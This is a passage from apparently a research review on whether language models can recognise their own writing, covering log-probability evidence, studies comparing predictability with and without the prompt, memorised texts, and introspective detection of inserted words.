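A model has one possible advantage over any outside classifier. The evidence for one candidate, P, over another, Q, is

log P(x) − log Q(x).

A classifier has to estimate this difference from samples of their writing. If the model under test is P, it can calculate the first term exactly, given the original prompt and sampling settings, and only has to estimate the second.

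The advantage is greatest when the model always chooses the most likely token, because it can then check whether the text exactly matches its own answer. If another model agrees with it on 90% of tokens, independently for each token, the chance that they agree on all 200 tokens of an answer is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. A near-perfect match would therefore identify the author almost with certainty, even if the two models' styles were too similar for a classifier to separate.

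With randomly sampled text, no single check is decisive, but the evidence from token probabilities adds up over many tokens. Ardoin and colleagues tested a simple version by measuring how predictable each summary was to the model. With the prompt, the model's own summary was more predictable than a human one in 97% to 99.7% of comparisons. Without the prompt, this fell to between 32% and 52%. A model can easily predict a name from the article when the article is in its prompt, but the same name is hard to predict without it, even if the model wrote the summary.

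Predictability alone also can't distinguish a model's own writing from text it has memorized. G. found that Llama's next-token predictions were very confident on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it correctly denied having written them. Llama must have used other information as well.

A model doesn't automatically use its token probabilities when it answers a question about authorship, and the results so far suggest that models use them poorly. G. and Lindsey found that entropy dropped most when a model's text appeared as its own reply. If models relied mainly on this signal to answer, we would expect them to be more accurate in that format than when the text was in a user's message. St. Amand and colleagues found that they were less accurate, though the two experiments used different models and tasks.

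Within a single conversation, a model may have another source of evidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can tell words they meant to write from words that someone else inserted into their reply, by checking the text against traces of their earlier intentions. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models largely settle on a topic before writing the first word of an open-ended answer, and become less certain if someone replaces the opening with one on a different topic. A classifier that sees only the finished text has no access to these traces, and neither does the model if someone pastes its text into a new conversation. Researchers therefore need to test self-recognition separately in the original conversation and in a new one.
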